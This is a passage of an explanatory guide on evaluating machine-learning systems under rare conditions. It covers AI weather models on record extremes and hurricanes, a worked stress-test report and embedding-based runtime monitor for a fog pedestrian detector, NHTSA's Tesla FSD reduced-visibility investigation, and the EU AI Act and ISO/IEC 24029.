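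One study compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, every AI model except Pangu-Weather predicted temperature better than HRES for most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts), and all of them predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The difference was greatest for short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

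Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of the temperature readings in the test, so the problem could hardly have shown up in overall scores. The large number of records overstates the evidence, though, because one heat wave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for several days. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the largest record per cell and month, and HRES still did better. This restriction removes most of the repetition over time but not between neighbouring cells.

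The AI models predicted too few record-breaking events and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew the further the weather went beyond the old record, as if each forecast had a soft upper limit near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate.

### How the score can decide the winner

Another possible explanation is that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, meaning each forecasts a single value for every place and time. They are trained to keep the average error small, which favors forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. Such forecasts are usually too mild when an extreme event occurs.

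An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose temperatures follow a bell curve around the seasonal normal with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. One forecast varies as much as the actual temperatures and has a correlation of 0.9 with them. A second, more cautious forecast always predicts 0.9 times the first forecast's departure from normal. The errors in the table are root mean square errors (the square root of the average squared error).

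| | Full-strength forecast | Cautious forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Error on all days | 1.79 degrees | 1.74 degrees |
| Error on days 12 degrees above normal | 2.1 degrees | 2.8 degrees |
| Average forecast for those days | 10.8 degrees above | 9.7 degrees above |
| Forecasts of at least 12 degrees above, per 100,000 days | 135 | 43 |

Days at least 12 degrees above normal occur 135 times in 100,000. The cautious forecast is more accurate than the other over all days combined, but it is less accurate on extreme days and predicts too few of them. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern. Yet the two forecasts contain the same information, because multiplication converts one into the other.

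The cautious forecast also falls short by another 0.19 degrees for every degree above normal, so errors that grow steadily with the size of the record don't prove that a forecast has an upper limit. With a strict limit, the error would grow by a full degree for each extra degree.

Testing models only on extremes that occurred favours a model that predicts extremes too often, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examined cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. They also raised and lowered the forecasts by various amounts and counted misses and false alarms. HRES again did better, which can't easily be explained by a difference in how readily the two models forecast extremes alone.

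*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) responds to their study. It reports that HRES does better when researchers select cases in which an extreme occurred, while AI models usually do better under scores that penalise false alarms more than misses. After separating calibration errors from lack of information, it finds that all the models contain about the same amount of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a score designed to compare the information in single-value forecasts. GraphCast and FuXi score better than HRES in most settings, even for record-breaking thresholds.

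Staff who issue warnings can use past errors to correct forecasts that are too mild, but only if the forecasts contain the right information. Without that correction, the forecasts will still miss the heat wave, so the errors that Zhang and colleagues measured are real failures for anyone who uses the raw output.

### Forecasts with many possible outcomes

Newer AI models are probabilistic. They produce an ensemble of perhaps 50 forecasts, each showing one way the weather might develop, so they don't have to average away a possible heat wave. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same data, but later tests have not supported this.

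*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land worldwide. The AI models did better in every region and at every lead time tested, and they missed fewer heat records. Measurements from weather stations confirmed the result, which matters because AI models might have an advantage when tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. The physics-based ensemble still did worse after statistical correction.

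*Beyond the record* (2026) also finds that probabilistic AI models do better on most of the variables and lead times it examines, even when conditions exceed local records. The claim that AI models can't forecast record-breaking weather is therefore too broad, since the evidence supports it only for the raw forecasts of several deterministic models. A record at one location may still be ordinary weather elsewhere in the training data.

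### An evaluation of 178 tropical cyclones

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones whose winds reached at least 64 knots (about 33 metres per second), the threshold for a hurricane. For each storm, they compared 15-day ensembles of 49 or 50 forecasts that started 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed.

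GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, were tested on the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. FGN and an operational version of GenCast were tested on the 53 storms from 2025, after further training on the starting conditions that ECMWF uses for its own forecasts. Both tests compared the models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Each forecast of a storm's path was scored by turning the ensemble's predicted positions into a map of probability density and taking the negative logarithm of the density at the storm's true position. These values were averaged over lead times, and a lower score is better. Storms were excluded if too few members of any ensemble contained a recognisable cyclone, which removed 19 of the earlier storms and 12 from 2025.

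| AI model | Storms scored | Better than the physics-based ensemble on |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 106 | 58% |
| GenCast | 106 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational | 41 | 78% |
| FGN | 41 | 90% |

FGN's average score was 12.13, compared with 13.06 for the physics-based ensemble, so FGN typically assigned about 2.5 times as much probability density to the true position. Its 90% figure comes from 41 storms in a single year, so the 95% interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The lead is still far too large to be chance. Part of the improvement over the earlier models may have nothing to do with the AI, because the physics-based ensemble also did worse at producing recognisable storms in 2025.

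FGN was also better at locating the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure. But both operational AI models underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. A town could therefore receive a good forecast of where a cyclone will strike but an underestimate of its strength. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors.

FGN and GenCast predicted cyclones with winds that were too weak and central pressures that were too high, but they kept the relationship between the two. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the predicted storms by wind speed and by central pressure, which should be lowest where winds are strongest. The correlation between these rankings was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the reference data.

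This error may come from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model also trained on a database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were on average as accurate as forecasts leading operational models made a day or more later. Better training data can apparently correct much of the error.

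The study does not test unprecedented storms. Hurricanes are rare, with cyclones occupying only about 0.5% of the grid in climate simulations, but the training data contain many of them. The study also includes only storms that became hurricanes, so a model that often predicted hurricanes that never formed would not have scored worse. Chalumeau and colleagues recommend adding periods without cyclones.

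### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different models on different kinds of extremes.

| Evidence | Type of AI forecast | Comparable events in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone experiment of 2025, all strong storms removed | Single value | None anywhere | Failed |
| Cyclone experiment of 2025, one ocean basin removed | Single value | In other basins | Had skill |
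| Sun and colleagues, Dubai | Single value | In other regions | Two of three models close at 5 days |
| Zhang and colleagues, local records | Single value | Not checked | Physics-based model better |
| Wessel and colleagues, local heat records | Ensemble | Not checked | AI models better |
| Chalumeau and colleagues, hurricanes | Ensemble | Many | AI models better on path, weaker on peak wind |

The results for local records changed when researchers used ensembles instead of single-value forecasts and scored them accordingly. In the cyclone experiment, the result depended on the training data, and the model failed only when that data contained no comparable storm anywhere. None of the later studies repeats that test with a current ensemble model, so it is still unknown whether such a model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its global training data.

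A warmer climate may eventually push much of the world's weather beyond the training range at once. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) tested AI models in such a climate by starting ten-day forecasts from a physics-based simulation of the year 2049. Over the ten days, Pangu-Weather's forecasts cooled by 0.7 degrees and those of AIFS by 0.4, back towards the climate of the training period. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their forecasts were checked against a simulation rather than real weather, but the drift suggests that good results on recent weather may not last.

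Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. Some researchers connect the two. The 2026 review cites a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China in which a regional physics-based model took the weather at the region's edges from the AI model Pangu-Weather. This combination gave useful forecasts of areas with 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a conventional global model supplied the weather at the edges.

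### Creating storms that nobody has seen

Records of past weather can't include next year's worst storm, so some researchers create storms of their own. A small change in today's weather can lead to a very different storm several days later. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) search for the changes that turn an ordinary hurricane into a disaster.

Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and struck Canada. They wanted it to turn west and hit the coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a model that solves the equations for large-scale air movement and adds learned corrections for everything else. The search minimises

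loss = (*h* − *g*)² + *α* × *D* + *β* × *N*.

Here *h* is a measure of air pressure near where Sandy came ashore, 48 hours into the forecast, and *g* is a very low target value. *D* is the average squared change to the starting temperatures, so a larger *α* keeps them closer to the real weather. *N* measures how abruptly the forecast changes in its first hour, and including it in the loss discourages unrealistic noise. NeuralGCM allows a program to calculate how each starting value affects the loss. The program adjusts all the values slightly to reduce the loss, runs the forecast again, and repeats this 1,000 times.

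| Forecast from NeuralGCM | Lowest pressure after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Real starting conditions | 976 hPa, near Nova Scotia |
| Altered start, *α* ten times the standard | 950 hPa |
| Altered start, *α* five times the standard | 940 hPa |
| Altered start, standard *α* | 919 hPa, off the US east coast |
| Altered start, no limit on changes | 896 hPa |

Sandy's minimum air pressure was 940 hectopascals (hPa), and lower values mean a stronger storm. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough, a southward dip in the high-altitude winds, which merged with the hurricane. Changing only the hurricane altered the forecast little. The method also turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms of 922 to 936 hPa at the same place.

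The results don't measure how likely such a storm is. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, with the same average size as the changes in their solution, and none produced a storm remotely like it. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of such changes would. The altered trough was also near the limit of the historical record. Its temperature fell to −22 °C at one point, while the lowest that balloons have measured over Wallops Island, Virginia, at that date and hour is −21 °C.

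Developers could test an AI weather model by starting it from these conditions and checking whether it predicts the storm. But the test needs a correct answer, and so far the only evidence that the storm would form comes from NeuralGCM. A search that tries a thousand times to produce a deep storm will exploit any error in NeuralGCM that makes storms too deep, so its result could just as easily reflect a flaw in the model as a real danger in the atmosphere.

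The search's coarse grid adds to the doubt. Its points were about 300 kilometres apart, too far to represent the core of a hurricane. For most of the two days, the model's ordinary forecast gave Fiona a central pressure of 985 to 990 hPa, while the real storm was at 930 to 935. Higher-resolution versions of NeuralGCM, started from the same altered conditions, produced storms of 927 and 929 hPa in nearly the same place. This is reassuring because each version has its own learned corrections. But all the versions share a design and were trained on the same kind of data, so they could share an error.

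*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that AI weather models respond wrongly to some changes in their starting conditions. In the real atmosphere and in physics-based models, very small initial differences grow extremely fast at first, but in the AI models tested they grew much more slowly. Pangu-Weather came closer to the physical behaviour when it advanced one hour at a time instead of 24, but its forecasts then remained skilful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the slow growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes.

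A common robustness test is hard to interpret. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), for example, adds random changes to the conditions from which an AI model forecasts a hurricane. If the forecast barely changes, the model may look robust only because it fails to reproduce the atmosphere's sensitivity to such changes.

The finding shows that a learned model can forecast ordinary weather very well and still respond incorrectly to altered starting conditions. It doesn't show that the altered Fiona is wrong, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues didn't test NeuralGCM, and they found that AI and physics-based models behave alike for larger differences. A second AI model would be a poor check, since Zhang and colleagues found that AI models tend to make errors on the same events.

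Hakim and Agrawal therefore call for running the altered conditions in a high-resolution physics-based model, which they have not yet done. If the storm appears there too, its path and pressure can serve as the reference for testing an AI forecaster. If it doesn't, the developer should leave the storm out of the test until someone finds out which model is wrong.

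## Reporting the result and watching for untested conditions in service

The people who decide whether to release a detector need to know where it passed, where it failed and what nobody tested. They can't learn any of this from a single miss rate for fog. A usable report has one row for each condition, with the number of real and perturbed examples, the failure rate and its bound, and the evidence that the perturbation is realistic. It also has rows for the untested conditions.

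### A report for the fog example

Suppose the developer has recorded more foggy drives since writing the specification and has taken one image from each, so the real images are independent. The report also uses the sweep of 1,000 scripted images at each visibility. Every pedestrian is within 20 metres, and the upper 95% bound on the miss rate must be below 5%.

| Visibility | Real images (missed) | Scripted images (missed) | Miss rate (upper bound) | Evidence for the script | Result |
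|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 400 (9) | 1,000 (22) | 2.3% (3.9%) | Agrees with real fog | Pass |
| 120 m | 400 (11) | 1,000 (27) | 2.8% (4.5%) | Agrees with real fog | Pass |
| 80 m | 150 (6) | 1,000 (40) | 4.0% (7.7%) | Agrees, but real images are few | Undecided |
| 50 m | 30 (1) | 1,000 (120) | 12% (14%) | None at this visibility | Fail |
| 30 m | None | 1,000 (430, of which 30 without a signal) | 3.0% without a signal (4.0%) | None at this visibility | Provisional pass |
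| Fog bank, 200 to 50 m | None | None | Unknown | None | Not tested |
| Fog at night | None | None | Unknown | None | Not tested |
| Fog with rain | None | None | Unknown | None | Not tested |

The miss rates in the first three rows come from the real images, and those for 50 and 30 metres come from the scripted ones. The report counts the two sets separately because the scripted images would otherwise dominate the combined rate. At 80 metres, combining them would lower the bound from 7.7% to 5.1%, although only 150 of the 1,150 images show real fog.

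At 50 metres, the detector had one miss in 30 real images, compared with a miss rate of 12% on the scripted ones. A detector with a true miss rate of 12% would do at least this well on 30 images about one time in nine, so the two results are consistent and the developer should act on the 12%.

A complete report also includes the false alarms per 1,000 images, the source of the images, the exact version of the model and the groups combined in each row. The sweep contains only 200 children at each visibility, and the detector misses nine of them at 120 metres, so the upper bound on their miss rate is 7.7%. Even in clear air, the bound for children is 5.8%. The specification has no separate limit for children, so the detector can pass at 120 metres without proof that it finds enough of them. The developer should add one and collect more images of children, or at least state the gap.

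### From the table to a decision

At 200 and 120 metres, the bounds are below the limit and are based on real images. If the developer accepts the gap for children, these rows support releasing the model for use in daytime fog without rain.

At 80 metres, the observed miss rate is below the limit but the bound is above it. Collecting more data could resolve this, but it could take a long time. If the true miss rate is 4%, the tester needs about 2,700 independent images for an 80% chance of passing, compared with about 250 for an improved detector that misses only 2%. Retraining may therefore take less effort than recording more fog, even though the tester would have to repeat every test on the new detector.

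The failure at 50 metres of visibility calls for a narrower design domain. The developer can raise the domain's minimum visibility from 50 metres to 120 metres until the detector improves. Ünal and colleagues say that a driving system outside its design domain should either refuse to switch on or promptly start a safe fallback. They add that developers should leave out roads whose conditions exceed the system's abilities, which would exclude the mountain road where fog cuts visibility to 30 metres every week.

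Below the new limit, the car has to signal that it can't operate safely and hand over to the driver or stop. A handover protects the pedestrian only if the driver has time to react and can see better than the camera. In the earlier harm calculation, drivers corrected only half of the extra misses in fog, so a safe stop is the better fallback in the thickest fog. The provisional pass at 30 metres depends entirely on these signals, because the detector misses 43% of pedestrians there.

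Nothing in the table supports driving in a fog bank, at night or in fog with rain. The developer can exclude these conditions from the design domain, but the exclusion works only if the car can detect them.

### Comparing live images with tested ones

Ünal and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could recognise conditions during a drive, but the best recall they measured, 0.73, is too low for this. An embedder can instead flag an image that looks unlike anything in the tested segments, without naming the condition. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a model's inputs or outputs during use. Beyond cars, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitors to vision-based landing.

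A simple monitor works as follows:

1. Before release, the developer embeds images from every condition that the detector passed. These are the reference embeddings.
2. In the car, the monitor embeds each new image and finds its ten nearest references.
3. It calculates the distance to each, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and averages the ten distances.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

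If the ten similarities average 0.72, the distance is 0.28, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.25 raises an alarm. The references should not include images taken in fog with 50 metres of visibility, because the detector fails in such fog and including them could keep the monitor from raising an alarm.

To set the threshold, the developer runs the monitor on familiar images from drives that supplied no references. If 100 of 10,000 such images have a distance above 0.25, that threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. The next table applies three thresholds to a fleet that passes a million pedestrians a year, 1,000 of them in fog with 50 metres of visibility and the rest in familiar conditions. The detector misses 120 of the 1,000 pedestrians in fog, as it did in the sweep.

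| Threshold | False alarms | Fog encounters flagged | Fog encounters not flagged | Pedestrians missed without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49,950 (5%) | 970 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 9,990 (1%) | 850 | 150 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 999 (0.1%) | 600 | 400 | 90 |

If the design domain now ends at 120 metres, the developer can apply the specification's rule for fog outside the domain, which allows at most 5% of pedestrians to be missed without a signal. Only the threshold of 0.20 meets this limit. With 0.25, the car misses 6% of pedestrians without a signal in 50-metre fog, although the same threshold was good enough in 30-metre fog. Thicker fog is easier to flag because it makes an image look less like the references. Fog is harder to flag when it is thick enough to hide a pedestrian but still leaves the street looking ordinary.

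The threshold of 0.20 produces about 50 false alarms for every correct one, and drivers who have to take over that often for no reason will start to ignore the request. The developer could use a milder response for weak alarms, such as slowing the car from 40 to 20 kilometres an hour, and request a takeover only above 0.25. With the specified reaction delay and braking, the slower car stops within about 6 metres instead of 18.

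Another option is to wait until several consecutive images exceed the threshold. This removes isolated false alarms, and the delay is acceptable when fog thickens slowly. But a car that enters a fog bank at 40 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres every second, so it can't wait long.

### Evaluations of embedding monitors

Pretrained embedders have done well at detecting unfamiliar driving images. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, describe a monitor that fits a statistical model to the embeddings of the training images. The model estimates the density of embeddings around a new image, which indicates how common similar images were in training. If the density is low, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. Unlike a measure of distance to a few neighbours, the fitted model takes the whole training set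 into account.

The method needs no examples of the conditions it has to detect. It covers both new kinds of objects and familiar scenes in a new style, such as unusual lighting. In the benchmark, embeddings combined with density estimates identified unfamiliar inputs better than existing methods that classify each input as familiar or unfamiliar.

That is good evidence for basing a monitor on a pretrained embedder, but it does not show whether the monitor will catch the detector's mistakes. An unfamiliar image can be harmless, such as one showing a new car model, and a detector can miss a pedestrian in an image that looks normal. A developer therefore has to test the monitor together with the detector.

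### When the monitor and the model fail together

The threshold table shows why the share of flagged images is a poor measure of safety. In the example, with a threshold of 0.25, the monitor flags 85% of the foggy encounters but raises no alarm for 60 of the 120 pedestrians the detector missed. If the monitor's failures were unrelated to the detector's, about 18 would be left without an alarm.

| Foggy encounters, threshold 0.25 | Flagged | Not flagged |
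|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found | 790 | 90 |
| Pedestrian missed | 60 | 60 |

The detector misses 40% of pedestrians in the images without an alarm, compared with 7% in the images with one. This could happen if a person in a grey coat blends into a grey wall while the rest of the street is clearly visible. The person occupies a small part of the image, so the embedding hardly changes. Both networks also receive the same camera image and may have learned from similar photographs, in which case an input that misleads one can easily mislead the other.

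Testers can run the monitor and the detector on the same stress-test images and count the misses that raise no alarm. To reduce that number, the developer needs a source of information that fails for different reasons, such as a visibility sensor or a nearby weather station. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as only one part of monitoring, and also calls for checks on the sensor data, the context, the flow of data through the system, the model's response time and its outputs.

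The paper calls for monitors that detect gradual changes in the data as well as single odd inputs. Suppose a fleet's monitor normally flags 1% of images and the share rises to 3% over a month. No single image may look alarming, but something has changed, perhaps the season, the region or a batch of replacement cameras. Because embeddings carry traces of the camera, new hardware could raise the share even if the detector works as well as before. Someone has to look at a sample of the flagged images to find the cause.

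The developer should also review a random sample of images that raised no alarm, since these include cases where both the detector and the monitor failed. Each new condition found this way becomes a row in the report. The developer may also need to retrain the model and the monitor and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

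Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a monitor with a similar purpose in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a car had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles in 2024.

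In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla began to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. At the same time, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

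In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the driving system had therefore failed together. The crashes don't show how often this happens, because cases where the alert came in time probably didn't end in a crash and so aren't on the list.

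Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. A developer also can't count failures in conditions that its field data doesn't label. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting.

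In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, and many of the answers would fill the columns of a stress-test report. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the following, among other things:

- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the monitor's training, validation and test data contained
- the monitor's correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, along with its thresholds
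- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility range or fog density where known
- which conditions of reduced visibility the system can't recognise at all
- whether changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking caused more missed detections.

NHTSA's last question is why Tesla changed one of its visibility alerts from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The change involves the same trade-off as the threshold table. A less intrusive alert makes false alarms easier to tolerate, but a driver may overlook it when it is correct.

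Other questions in the letter concern what Tesla has told the public. One is whether a statement by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions" matches the system's intended and demonstrated abilities. Taken literally, the statement describes a design domain without limits, which no set of stress tests could support.

The letter requests the total distance driven with FSD each month, but not the distance driven in fog or glare, so even complete figures would not give a crash rate for reduced visibility.

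On 6 August 2026 NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer eight of its 24 requests. According to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), the answer about unnecessary braking was due on 23 September, but the counts of fog, glare and dust examples were still due on 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article about a crash on 13 October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way. NHTSA's documents refer to concerns and an "alleged defect", so the agency has not established that the monitor is defective.

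The case already matters for testing because the conditions were fairly ordinary. The July letter calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" in everyday driving, and any list based on a standard taxonomy would include all three. The crashes also show that a driver's duty to supervise is a weak safeguard if the system doesn't warn the driver in time.

### The EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029

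Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. Developers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve this, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and lists no conditions to test. A developer could use the fog report as evidence of robustness, but would still have to justify the 5% limit.

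These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of electricity, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to the pedestrian detector, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.

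ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of documents on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods for assessing robustness. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to check by mathematical proof whether a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined range. Neither part specifies which weather a car should handle, how many images a test needs or what miss rate is acceptable.

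A formal proof can establish more than a sweep, because it covers every value in a range instead of a few chosen levels. In principle, it could show that the detector finds the pedestrian in one photograph at every visibility from 200 to 50 metres. But the proof would apply only to fog that follows the script's formula, and the developer would need another proof for each new photograph.
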